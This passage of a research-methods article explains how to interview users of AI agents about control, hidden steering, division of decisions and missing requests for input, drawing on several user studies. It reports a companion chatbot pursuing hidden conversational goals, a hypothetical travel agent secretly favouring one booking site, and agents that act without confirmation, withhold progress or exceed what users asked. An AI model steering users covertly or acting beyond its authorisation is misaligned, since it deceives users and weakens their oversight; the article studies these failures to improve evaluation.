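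**Whether users want control.** Shome and colleagues' codebook has a label for the view that too much user control undermines the value of an agent. Among participants making slides, some wanted to be closely involved in the design of each slide, while others were content to let the agent propose an outline and build on it. In the most informative answers, users say what they would trade, for example "I'd want to approve the flights, but not if it also asked me about every museum." Even a clear answer applies only to one task, and the same person may want much more say over a trip they are really paying for.

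### Failures and steering that users miss

All four questions depend on what the user noticed. Problems with Operator were hard to notice because it often froze without an error message. Some participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or a mistake of their own. A person who blames their own computer has no reason to want to stop the agent. If asked whether they wanted to, they would truthfully say no, and a researcher could wrongly count them as satisfied with their control.

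Shome and colleagues do not report how many users missed Operator's errors, and the problem may be larger than their sessions suggest. When the agent got stuck, the interviewer asked participants how they understood the blockage and how they might recover. Participants could infer from these questions that something was wrong, a hint that people working alone at home would not get.

Steering, in which a system moves a session in a direction the user did not choose, can be harder to notice than a frozen screen because it may leave no visible sign. A log may not show it either unless it includes the system's hidden instructions. For example, if an AI travel agent had instructions to favour one booking site, its user would see a normal list of hotels.

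In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied steering by hiding a chatbot's goals and revealing them in the interview. Their chatbot, Day, was a companion that only talked, so it was not an agent. In the summer of 2025, 22 adults chatted with it for about a month. Each person averaged nearly nine sessions and 168 messages in total. Before each session, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier chats and wrote a profile of the person, advice on how to talk to them, a list of shared memories and a set of goals. Claude Sonnet 4 then held the conversation with these notes in its instructions.

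Day either stayed on a topic and dug deeper, even when the person tried to deflect (the "vertical" strategy), or moved between topics to discover new things about the person (the "horizontal" strategy). The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates without telling anyone, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

The interview lasted about 40 minutes and had three stages. For the first 20 minutes, participants went through their own chat history, highlighted whatever they found notable and explained why, while the interviewer asked only short questions such as "what stands out here?" They then spent 10 minutes reading anonymised excerpts from other people's chats with Day. In the last stage, the interviewer showed them the notes Gemini had written about them, including the goals, and asked how this changed their view of the past conversations.

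Eleven of the 22 participants said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Yun and colleagues present this as the participants' view before the reveal. P16 had felt "pushed" by constant questions, and P20 described "just responding to Day, who had more control".

Yun and colleagues report that all 22 participants reinterpreted their conversations after the reveal. P19 hadn't known there were any goals. P16 now called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Eleven people became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. One had thought Day had learned to avoid deep topics, then realised that the horizontal version never pursued them. However, 16 of the 22 still credited Day with adapting.

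Twelve people also said after the reveal that they wanted to set limits, such as telling Day to stop digging when they were tired. Some might never have thought of asking for such a setting before they learned that Day had a strategy. Participants asked whether they want more control may therefore answer differently once they know what the system was doing.

The figure of 22 out of 22 is probably too high if it counts people who came to feel less in control. P4 said the strategy didn't matter, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. P12 approved of the design because it kept the conversation from going flat. P12 would have preferred not to know about it, though, and worried about "constantly thinking about it" while chatting.

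### Whether a reveal creates the feeling it measures

The reveal may have caused the reactions it was meant to uncover. Participants read a psychological profile of themselves and tactics for handling them. One displayed goal was to understand the roots of a person's guilt. Many people would feel managed after reading such a file, even if it had never changed a reply. The interviewer could also ask whether the goals and insights felt "accurate, invasive, or helpful", which suggests the word "invasive" to the participant. There was no comparison group, and everyone had just read other people's chats, which may have caused part of the change.

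The reveal also gave participants a ready-made explanation for whatever had puzzled them. Under both strategies, Day's basic instructions were to admit when it was bored, and it was free to change the subject. A participant who blames the horizontal strategy for an abrupt change of topic may therefore be wrong about the cause. The participants in Maier's cord experiment made a similar mistake when they credited the useless hint.

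But the reveal cannot explain what people did during the month, before they knew about the strategies. P1 grew tired of following Day's lead and began to question it instead. P4 answered Day's questions with questions. P9 was annoyed and ended one session after ten messages. Researchers can confirm such behaviour in the chat logs, and it fits the complaints about being led.

The objection therefore applies to only some of the answers. Participants' answers before the reveal are fair evidence of how much control they felt, especially when they match the logs. Their later answers are poor evidence of that, but good evidence of whether they accept the arrangement once they know about it. Researchers should report the two sets separately and never count "now I feel manipulated" as a feeling the person had during the session.

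A reveal would be more informative if the interviewer first asked, "Do you think the system was trying to take this anywhere in particular?" and wrote down the guess. If people who had the vertical version describe going deeper into one topic, and people who had the horizontal version describe moving between topics, they had noticed the steering. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's test, because the researchers know the true answer and can also ask outsiders to guess it from a general description.

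The other addition is a sham reveal. Some participants would use a chatbot that has no goals, and the researchers would then show them goals written after the last session. If these participants report recognising the "steering" as often as the others do, the reveal itself is prompting them to report it. The researchers would have to tell them about the deception before they leave.

In a study of the travel agent that favours one booking site, the interviewer would first ask participants what they think determined which hotels appeared. The interviewer would only then show them the instruction to favour that site and ask whether they mind it.

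### Users who want less control

Many users would rather have less control, although more control has looked like an improvement so far. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 are a strong case because they knew the tools well. All 17 used coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for work, and 12 did so daily. The interviews covered their general practice rather than a single session, so their answers are less closely tied to particular events than those in a post-interaction interview.

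Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They could watch the agent run and step in, and they reviewed the result at the end. They rarely watched, though, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning. "I don't care what it does in between," said P16, who looked at the plan and the outcome.

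These developers had moved most of their effort to planning and review, so a researcher who asked only about stopping or redirecting a running agent could wrongly conclude that they had little control, or little interest in it. The question about wanting to stop, change or undo something should therefore also cover the time before the agent starts and after it finishes.

Participants wanted more control when the stakes were higher. P01 was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. P17, writing code for a larger system that colleagues depended on, read and approved every line. An interviewer who asks about control in general would miss this difference, so the question needs to name the task.

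P04 and several other developers, however, felt that they had little control over how an agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues trace this partly to developers relying on prompts and neglecting custom instructions, the standing rules that an agent reads before each task. P13 had kept the default settings. Like the novices, these developers had some means of control that they didn't use.

Reviewing at the end can also give a false sense of control. To save time, some of these developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, or that the code was right because the tests passed. Others skimmed, and some trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. If a user says "I check everything at the end", the interviewer learns how they prefer to work, but not whether they could catch and reverse a bad change.

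These interviews may not generalise, because 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers and nobody compared their accounts with logs. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run, and Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that this shaped the four categories. When working on production software, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. P12 said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which leaves little to watch and little reason to interrupt. An agent that works for several hours can go much further wrong before anyone checks its work.

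Their guide also asks developers to describe "the types of interventions you make", which assumes that they make some. A better question for a post-interaction interview is "What did you do while it was running?", because participants can answer that they stepped away.

Users of other systems are just as divided. Three of the six people who tried Contextify preferred to let the AI do the organising, and P5 believed that AI "can handle everything". But P1 worried that people who only click "accept" end up with an "empty head". P4 welcomed the system's suggestions while brainstorming but not after choosing a direction, so one person's preference can change within a session. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that operate websites and apps.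 They found that users wanted more control over agents, but that too many requests for confirmation disrupted their work.

These wishes are compatible if people want the power to step in but don't want to have to use it. In the spreadsheet study, for example, far more people praised the editable plan than edited it in the plan pane. People may therefore want a stop button even if they rarely use it, and their praise for it is poor evidence that they would accept frequent interruptions.

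To separate the two, the interviewer should mention the drawback of having more control. Most people have no reason to say no to "Would you have liked more control?" They have to weigh control against delay when asked, "Would you have wanted to approve the hotel, if the agent had to wait until you came back?" That question is still hypothetical, and people predict their own reactions badly. If there is time for another task, researchers can let participants choose between using a version of the agent that stops for approval and one that doesn't, then ask why they chose it.

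## Questions about who did what

One question in the Human Tool guide is whether the task allocation was reasonable. A participant who says no may mean that the agent did nearly all the work, or that it took over something they wanted to keep, such as choosing the hotel. Or they may resent having spent the session on the dull work of managing the agent, such as waiting, signing in and correcting mistakes. Each complaint needs a different remedy, but an unequal split doesn't need fixing if the user wanted it.

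Participants also have to guess whether the question refers to the work or to the decisions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, shows how far the two can differ. A language model read about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt typically set off about ten actions by Claude. Two users could therefore describe the same kind of session differently, one saying "it did everything" and the other "I told it what to do".

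### A list of steps

Instead of asking for one judgement, the interviewer can go through the steps of the session and ask three things about each:

1. Who did this?
2. Who decided how it turned out?
3. Whom would you have wanted to decide?

For example, if the agent finds five flights and the user picks one, the agent did most of the work but the user decided. Participants can also answer "both of us" or "I don't mind".

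The following example is invented. A user plans a trip with an agent, and the interview produces this list:

| Step | Who did it | Who decided | Whom the user wanted to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the dates and the budget | User | User | User |
| Search the travel sites | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Find and book a flight | Agent | User | User |
| Find a part of town to stay in | Agent | Agent | User |
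| Book a room | Agent | Agent | User |
| Find restaurants | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Put the sights in order | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Plan the transport between them | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The agent did seven of the eight steps and decided six. The user decided two and wanted to decide two more, the part of town and the room. The problem is who decided those two steps, not how many steps the agent did. If the user had looked up the restaurants personally, the agent would have done six steps and the user two, but both complaints would remain. Having the agent stop and ask at the two disputed steps would fix the problem, and the agent would still do seven of the eight steps.

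Researchers should compare the last two columns row by row, because the totals can match even when the steps differ. Suppose another user decided the flight and the restaurants but wanted to decide the flight and the room. Both totals are two, but two steps are misallocated, because the user wanted to decide the room instead of the restaurants.

The number of steps depends on how finely the interviewer divides the work. Splitting "find restaurants" into lunches and dinners would give the agent another step without changing anything in the session. A useful rule is to list the choices a traveller might care about, not every page the agent opened. In a study with two systems, the interviewer should use the same list for both. The number of misallocated steps also depends on this division, so a report should name the steps as well as count them.

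Participants should first list the steps from memory. The interviewer can then add any steps that appear only in the log and mark them as additions. A participant who never mentioned the part of town, for example, may not have known that anyone chose it, and the interviewer should check this before asking who should have chosen it.

Hindsight can influence answers to the third question, so the interviewer should compare them with the note the participant wrote before the session. The interviewer can also ask about steps that turned out well. If participants wish they had decided one of those steps themselves, the reason can't be disappointment with how it turned out.

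### When the user's job is to manage the agent

The invented list has no row for signing in to a booking site or for reminding the agent to stay within the budget. A list of the steps in planning a trip will miss that reminder, because a user planning alone wouldn't need to give it. The interviewer should therefore ask, "What did you have to do because you were using the agent?" and add the answers as rows. For these rows, a better third question is "Would you gladly have skipped this?"

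In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared two coding tools in April and May 2025. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions, while the agent OpenHands, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, edits files and runs programs itself. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. They spent 40 minutes with each tool and then completed a written survey.

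With Copilot, participants set up the software environment and ran the code to test it themselves. The setup took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands did most of this work for them, while they told it to run the code, asked what it had changed and reported what still didn't work. They solved 60 percent of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25 percent with Copilot. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may be moving into a more managerial role, in which they direct and correct the agent's work.

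The same role suited some participants and annoyed others. One compared OpenHands to an autopilot and liked being able to let it run. Another found it "a little hard to control", and a third wrote "im just kind of sitting there". On average, participants reported less mental effort with the agent but were not clearly more satisfied. These reactions would have been hard to predict from the division of work alone.

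The comment about sitting there also concerns waiting time, which the study's measure of effort leaves out. For correct solutions, Chen and colleagues report that users spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. For OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent's last action and its first action after the user's next message. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. By these averages, OpenHands saved users about half their time if they did other things while it worked, but none if they watched the screen. An interviewer can find out which applies by asking what the participant did while the agent worked.

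Another participant hadn't expected the agent to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. This suggests that a user asked who should have decided a step might also answer that nobody should have, because they didn't want the step at all.

These accounts have two weaknesses as evidence about task allocation. Participants answered in writing, so nobody could ask them which step had been hard to control. The researchers had also set the tasks, as with the Human Tool trips, so participants had little reason to care what the agent decided. Most just pasted the instructions into the tool.

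Developers working on their own projects also describe trading one chore for another. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used Claude. They tended to hand over work that was boring or easy to check, and to keep design and high-level thinking for themselves. On average, they said that 44 percent of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed. But some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, generally because they had to clean up its code and understand something they hadn't written. An interviewer who asks only which tasks the agent took over may not hear about this extra work.

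How much a dull job matters also depends on what is at stake. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had people play a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. Participants knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work. In the first experiment, with 200 people, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, since it took 3.0 points of dislike to offset a point of accuracy, compared with 4.1 points of enjoyment.

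Another 600 people also knew the stakes. About three points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy when the stakes were low, and about six when they were high. The participants were acting as managers for an imaginary worker, so the figures don't show how people weigh their own boredom. They are still a reason to ask, "Would you do that checking again for a trip you were paying for?", because a user who found the checking tedious may still think it was their job.

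### The Human Agency Scale

Participants describe who decided a step in many ways, such as "it ran things by me" or "I just steered". Researchers can sort these answers with the five-level Human Agency Scale. Shao, Zope and colleagues developed the scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) to describe how much human involvement a task needs. The trip examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Definition | Example |
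|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own | The agent plans the transport between sights |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best | The user names a cuisine and the agent picks the restaurants |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either alone | The two trade suggestions until they settle on a flight |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | The agent can't choose a part of town until the user describes what should be nearby |
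| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | The user directs every search and every comparison |

Shao and colleagues stress that higher levels are not inherently better. This makes the scale suitable for interviews, because a user who wanted H1 for the transport and got it has no reason to complain. The researcher can rate each step twice, once for what happened and once for what the user wanted, and the difference shows the direction and size of any mismatch. If the agent booked the room at H1 and the user wanted H3, the user wanted to be consulted but not to do the booking.

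The scale works less well as a question to participants. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations used it to rate tasks from their own jobs. The researchers describe the ratings as the level that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A teacher may believe that an agent could write a school report alone and still want to write it themselves. It is safer to ask separately what the agent could have done alone and what the participant wanted to do, then assign the level afterwards.

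Assigning levels also takes judgement. In the study, 52 AI experts rated which level was feasible for each task, and their agreement was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were rating general descriptions of tasks, and a researcher with a participant's account of a single step has more detail to judge from.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later applied the scale to 249,834 conversations held on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. In 72 percent, the human led and the AI assisted, which the study labels H4. Another 18.2 percent were at H1 or H2, but this share varied widely by task. It was 58.7 percent for presentation slides and 4.9 percent for personal medical guidance. Almost every kind of task included conversations across the whole range, so an interviewer can't assume that everyone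 who plans a trip wants the same role in it.

The figures may not apply to agents, because the sample contained ordinary chats and excluded Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent products. The labels also have different meanings in the two studies. In the 2025 survey, H4 means that the agent needs human input to finish, while in the later study it means that the human leads. A person can lead a task that the AI could have finished alone, so H4 in the later study doesn't show that the AI needed help.

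A language model, not the users, assigned the levels. Shao and colleagues first compared its labels with their own on ten conversations for each characteristic they studied, such as human agency. Initial accuracy was 56 percent, and they revised the model's instructions until it reached 100 percent on the same conversations. This shows that they had fixed the errors they knew about, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations. Someone whose chat was labeled human-led may have felt that the AI was leading, and researchers could learn this only by interviewing them.

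### Why a single percentage misleads

Instead of using the step list, researchers can ask for the split as a percentage. For example, one item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has eleven answers, from "100% agentic, 0% conversational" to the reverse. The answers are easy to average, but people have to decide for themselves what they are dividing. An artist in another Anthropic study described the work as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". This referred to concepts, and the artist might have given a very different figure for hours of work or final choices.

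People can understand the word "delegate" differently. More than half of the Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 percent of their work to Claude. Anthropic points out that some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight. Two engineers who work in the same way could therefore give different percentages.

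### The gap between interviews and usage data

The artist was one of 1,250 professionals whom Anthropic (2025) interviewed for 10 to 15 minutes each, using an AI interviewer. Sixty-five percent described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning it works with them on a task, and 35 percent as automation, meaning it performs the task directly. Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude had found a much more even split, with 47 percent of tasks classed as augmentation and 49 percent as automation.

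It is tempting to conclude that people exaggerate their own part. Anthropic is more careful and lists five possible explanations:

- The interviewees, who came from crowdwork platforms, may differ from the Claude users in the earlier analysis.
- Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.
- People may use different companies' AI products for different tasks.
- What people say about their use may differ from what they do.
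- Professionals may see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest.

Only the last two concern how well people describe the split. The other three would produce the gap even if everyone had described their own use accurately.

The two results also count different things, which may matter more than any of these. The interview figure is a share of people, and the usage figure is a share of tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 people collaborate with AI on 60 percent of their tasks, the other 35 do so on 23 percent, and everyone has the same number of tasks. Then 65 percent of the people can truthfully say they mainly collaborate, although only 47 percent of the tasks are collaborative. In this invented example, the whole gap appears even though everyone reports accurately.

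The definition of automation could also widen the gap. In its usage data, Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an order, even if they then ask for changes, such as a more casual email. Someone who went through four drafts this way might reasonably say "we wrote it together".

Some evidence suggests that people rework the output later. In *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, workers reported using 66 percent of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revision, and just 6 percent with no changes. So most outputs get some editing, and a chat log will miss edits made in another program. But most of the editing is light, and a small change, such as replacing two words in a finished email, hardly makes the work a joint effort. These figures are also self-reported, so they can't prove that self-reports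 are accurate.

The usage figure also changes over time. In a later report on Claude.ai, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations. Using that later data would have narrowed the gap of 18 percentage points.

A survey that linked people's answers to their usage could have settled much of this, because it would compare people with themselves. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a random sample of up to 20 sessions each, including Claude Code and Cowork sessions. This removes the difference in samples, but the published results concern another question. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year. People who used Claude in more automated ways gave higher estimates.

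That is an opinion about what AI can do, not a description of how the person uses it. A lawyer might believe that AI could draft most contracts and still work through each one with it line by line. The report doesn't compare people's accounts of their own use with their sessions, so it can't show whether those accounts are accurate. Asking "In how many of your last ten sessions did Claude do the task on its own?" would have allowed the comparison. For now, the gap between 65 and 47 percent is not good evidence that people misjudge the split, and it is even weaker evidence that they misjudge it by 18 points.

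### Showing people who shaped the plan

A more direct test is to have people describe one session and then show them its log. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) did this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* using CoTrace, software that estimates who shaped the goal of a conversation.

CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and the requirements it should meet, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model splits each message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying out work or neither. It then traces who created, revised or deleted each requirement and scores how much earlier actions influenced it. If the AI asks about walking distances and the user then requests a rest stop, the user created the requirement but the AI gets some credit for it. Each side's contribution to shaping a requirement is the sum of the influence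 scores of its shaping actions. CoTrace adds up each side's work on carrying out the plan in the same way.

In 638 real chat logs, users did 75 to 89 percent of the work of shaping goals and requirements, depending on the kind of task, while the AI did 96 to 99 percent of the work of carrying them out. The AI did a larger share of the shaping for specific requirements than for overall goals. Similarly, people using Claude Code made most of the planning decisions but few of the others.

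Kim and colleagues also found that agents contributed fewer requirements than chatbots (18 percent versus 38 percent in planning tasks). This doesn't mean that agents leave more to the user. In simulated sessions, agents that could act without messaging the user first mostly sent messages to report what they had already done. An agent that books a room with one bed without saying so may never state a requirement that CoTrace can count. A step list would include the bed if the interviewer has a record of the booking.

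In the user study, ten frequent AI users planned trips, once with an AI and once with another person. They rated their own and the AI's contributions on five-point scales, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation with the AI, and rated the contributions again. They also gave semi-structured interviews. Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something new about the collaboration. P1 was surprised by how much the AI had decided without instructions. P6 said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

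Participants lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average, and none raised it. So they had overestimated how much they did, at least by the standard of CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of the AI's part in shaping the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, but in both directions, and ended 0.4 points lower. Some participants decided that the AI had shaped the plan less than they had believed, which hidden AI decisions alone would not explain. Both the ratings and the quotations indicate that people were unsure who had decided what, but they don't show that people generally gave the AI too little credit.

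The sample of ten people was small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have adjusted their ratings towards the numerical scores in the display. No comparison group reread the plain conversation, so it is unclear whether the change came from seeing the log again or from CoTrace's interpretation of it.

An interviewer can avoid part of this problem by using a plain log without scores. The participant looks through the log, then uses a different colour to correct the list of steps they wrote from memory. The corrections show which steps they had missed or wrongly credited to themselves or the agent.

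The corrected list still needs the third question. P6 accepted the outputs and knew who had made the small decisions, but we can't tell from this whether P6 minded the split. An interviewer could have asked, "Which of those decisions would you want to make yourself next time?" If P6 had answered "none", a designer would have had no reason to change the split.

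## Questions about information flow and requests for input that never came

The Human Tool guide includes versions of two questions about how information flowed between the user and the agent: "Was it two-way or one-way?" and "Should the agent have asked you for input but didn't?" Both are hard to answer well. For the first, users must choose between two labels, and an answer of "one-way" doesn't show which side failed to respond. The second requires them to remember something that did not happen.

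### Which way the information failed to flow

Suppose three people each describe a trip-planning session with an agent as one-way. The first had set a budget, and the agent ignored it. The second watched the agent work for ten minutes without finding out what it was doing. The third answered many questions and heard nothing back until the plan appeared. A designer who knows only that all three said "one-way" can't tell whether to make the agent follow instructions better or report more about its work.

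Bansal and colleagues treat the two directions separately. Users have to get across what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time. The agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, whether it has caused any side effects and whether it has reached the goal. An interviewer can keep the directions apart with three questions:

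1. What did you tell the agent that it used?
2. What did you tell it that it ignored?
3. What did you learn only afterwards?

The answers still need checking against the log, because users can be wrong about which way information failed to flow. For example, a user asks for a room with a balcony, gets one without and reports that the agent ignored the request. The log shows that the agent searched for balconies, found none within the budget and never told the user. This problem belongs under the third question, because the agent used the user's information but didn't report back.

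Users can also give an agent too much credit. If they wanted a quiet hotel and got one, they may assume the agent acted on their request, when it had only sorted the hotels by price. "How could you tell?" is a useful follow-up. Interviewers can also ask "Was there anything you wanted to tell it but didn't?", since some Manus users held back messages for fear of derailing the agent.

### What Collaborative Gym found

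Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, looked for such failures in the logs. They built a web application in which a person and an agent share a workspace and can both act or send messages at any time. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The agent ran on GPT-4o and chose at each step whether to send a message, work on the task or wait.

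The researchers read all 150 sessions and identified 26 types of failure in five groups. Three of the researchers then labelled these sessions by hand, along with another 150 in which a language model played the user. Of the sessions with real users, 65 percent contained a communication failure, meaning a breakdown in the exchange of information. Forty percent contained a failure of situational awareness, in which the agent lost track of the task or the conversation, for example by asking for something the user had already told it.

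The individual types are more useful to an interviewer than these totals. The table pairs each of five types with a question that could reveal the same failure in an interview.

| What the agent did | Share of real-user sessions | Interview question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no progress updates or notice that it had finished | 33% | What did you learn only afterwards? |
| Acted without first confirming or communicating the action | 29% | Should it have told you, asked you, or neither? |
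| Took a critical action without confirmation | 18% | Should it have asked you? |
| Repeated questions, neglecting earlier exchanges | 13% | What did you tell it that it ignored? |
| Did not seek clarification of an unclear or incomplete request | 11% | Should it have asked you? |

The 29 percent figure combines two complaints. A user who wanted to hear about an action before it happened may not have wanted to approve it. The labels also reflect the researchers' judgement, not the users'. People who planned trips rated their satisfaction with the collaboration at 3.78 out of 5 on average, so some may not have minded the failures the researchers counted.

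Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the two sides took the initiative. A language model marked each message that directed the work or tried to establish a shared understanding. The score is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*), where *p* is the user's share of the marked messages. It is 0 if one side sent them all and 1 if they were evenly split. In one session the user sent three quarters of the marked messages, which gives 0.81. The score would have been the same if the agent had sent three quarters, so, like the word "one-way", it doesn't show which side was responsible for the imbalance.

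Information can flow in both directions in a session that scores 0. In a session about the effect of COVID-19 on birth rates, the agent sent all the marked messages, but the user kept answering its questions. The agent also agreed when the user told it to remove the rows with non-numeric values.

Giving an agent the means to send messages is not enough to make it collaborate well, according to the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Agents did better with an added planning step in which they explicitly chose between messaging, acting and waiting. When GPT-4o planned trips with a simulated user, this step raised the initiative score from 0.42 to 0.90. Because an agent that can ask for input may still not do it, an interviewer shouldn't assume that communication went both ways just because the session had a chat box.

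*Collaborative Gym* reports situational awareness failures with real users at 40 percent in its failure breakdown but at 80 percent in its conference abstract. The breakdown gives 80 percent for communication failures with simulated users, so the abstract probably repeats that number by mistake, and 40 percent is the figure to use.

In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues compared the shared workspace with a version in which the user and agent had to take turns. Seventy percent of participants preferred being able to step in at any time, but everyone used the turn-taking version first, so practice may explain some of the preference. One participant who liked the freer version still wanted the agent to ask for help when it hit an error.

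### Noticing that nobody asked

The novices who used Operator and Manus told Shome and colleagues about several times when the agent failed to ask for their input. None of the printed sample questions covers this, but the codebook has a label for an agent that did not clarify what the user wanted.

P22 complained about the hotel room while explaining a lack of trust in the agent. The complaint is good evidence because P22 named particular choices, which a researcher can look for in the log. P19 thought the agent's slides covered 70 to 80 percent of what was needed and said, "I was waiting for it to ask me for some more information." P19 had this expectation during the session, so the recording may contain some sign of it, such as a long pause before P19's next message.

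P16 described a harder problem, in which something obvious to a person may not be obvious to the AI, "so it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The user notices the gap only later. They never wished during the session that the AI would ask, so they have no such wish to report afterwards.

Users may also describe the same failure without mentioning a question. P30 asked for a slide deck about bats, got a stream of photographs with little text, and complained that the agent had taken them for an expert on bats. The agent could have prevented this by asking how much P30 already knew, but an interviewer who asked only about missing questions might not have heard about it. It is therefore also worth asking, "What did the agent assume about you?"

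Most of these gaps were visible in the result. P30 could see that the slides lacked text, and a traveller can see that a room has one bed. But a cancellation rule or an extra fee may not appear in the plan at all. Ericsson and Simon argue that people cannot report what they never attended to, so rewording the question will not reveal such choices. The interviewer has to show these choices to the user.

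### Marking the choices the agent made alone

The remedy is a list of the choices that the agent made without the user, which the user then marks. It takes five steps.

1. **Write down what the user authorised.** Researchers should read every message from the user, including later corrections. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which looks for coding agents that do more than the user asked, has a useful rule for this: a question is not a request. A developer who asks "Why is this slow?" wants a diagnosis and has not given permission to rewrite the code. In the same way, "Are there any hotels near the river?" does not authorise a booking.

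2. **Find the choices in the log.** A choice belongs on the list if the user had left it open and the agent picked one of several workable options. Tang and colleagues had their agent call on the user at similar points: when a preference was unclear, when someone had to take responsibility for a trade-off such as cost against comfort, and when several solutions met the constraints. If the agent did the work and only then asked whether to continue, the choice still counts as one it made alone.

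3. **Write one neutral line for each choice.** "Chose a hotel in the old town" is better than "Chose the hotel without asking you". The lines should follow the order of the log and leave out the agent's reasons.

4. **Ask the open question first.** Before showing the list, the interviewer asks whether there was any choice the user would have liked to be asked about, and writes down the answer.

5. **Have the user mark every line.** The three marks are "fine", "should have told me" and "should have asked me".

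A record of the agent's permissions cannot replace the second step, because a user who lets an agent book hotels has not agreed to every hotel it might choose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than the users had asked.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book flights and three nights in Lisbon for two people, for less than €1,200. The log contains 14 choices that the agent made alone.

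| Choice | User's mark |
|---|---|
| Flew from the nearer airport | Fine |
| Took a morning flight | Fine |
| Bought tickets without checked bags | Should have told me |
| Picked two seats side by side | Fine |
| Looked at hotels but not apartments | Fine |
| Chose a hotel in the old town | Should have asked me |
| Took a non-refundable room rate | Should have asked me |
| Took a room on an upper floor | Fine |
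| Left the city tax out of the total | Should have told me |
| Put the tile museum on Saturday | Fine |
| Replaced the restaurant it had first proposed | Should have told me |
| Put the castle before lunch | Fine |
| Left Sunday evening free | Fine |
| Chose the metro from the airport | Fine |

Nine of the agent's choices were fine, three should have been reported to the user, and two should have been preceded by a question. When the interviewer asked the open question beforehand, the user recalled only one of those two, the part of town. The user couldn't have recalled the other because they hadn't known that the room was non-refundable.

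The nine "fine" marks also show where the agent doesn't need to ask. If the designers responded to the complaint about the hotel by making the agent ask about everything, it would stop 14 times, and 12 of those stops would be unwanted. The marks support adding only two questions during the work and three lines to the final summary.

For each line marked "should have asked me", the interviewer should also ask, "What would you have answered?" The user might have paid more for a refundable room, in which case the agent's failure to ask changed the trip. If the user would have chosen the old town anyway, asking would not have changed the result, but the user may still have a fair complaint about feeling a lack of control.

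### How far to trust the marks

People who have to judge a list of 14 choices may feel that they ought to object to some of them, and saying that the agent should have asked takes no effort. To check for this, the interviewer can add a choice that the user made, such as the number of nights. A user who marks that line "should have asked me" is not reading carefully. The interviewer can also end by mentioning the interruptions that asking would have caused: "You've marked five places where it should have asked. Would you have wanted it to stop five times?"

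Hindsight can affect the marks as it affects answers about who should have decided a step, and the same checks apply. But the note written before the session helps less here, because few people would think to write "cancellation terms" in it.

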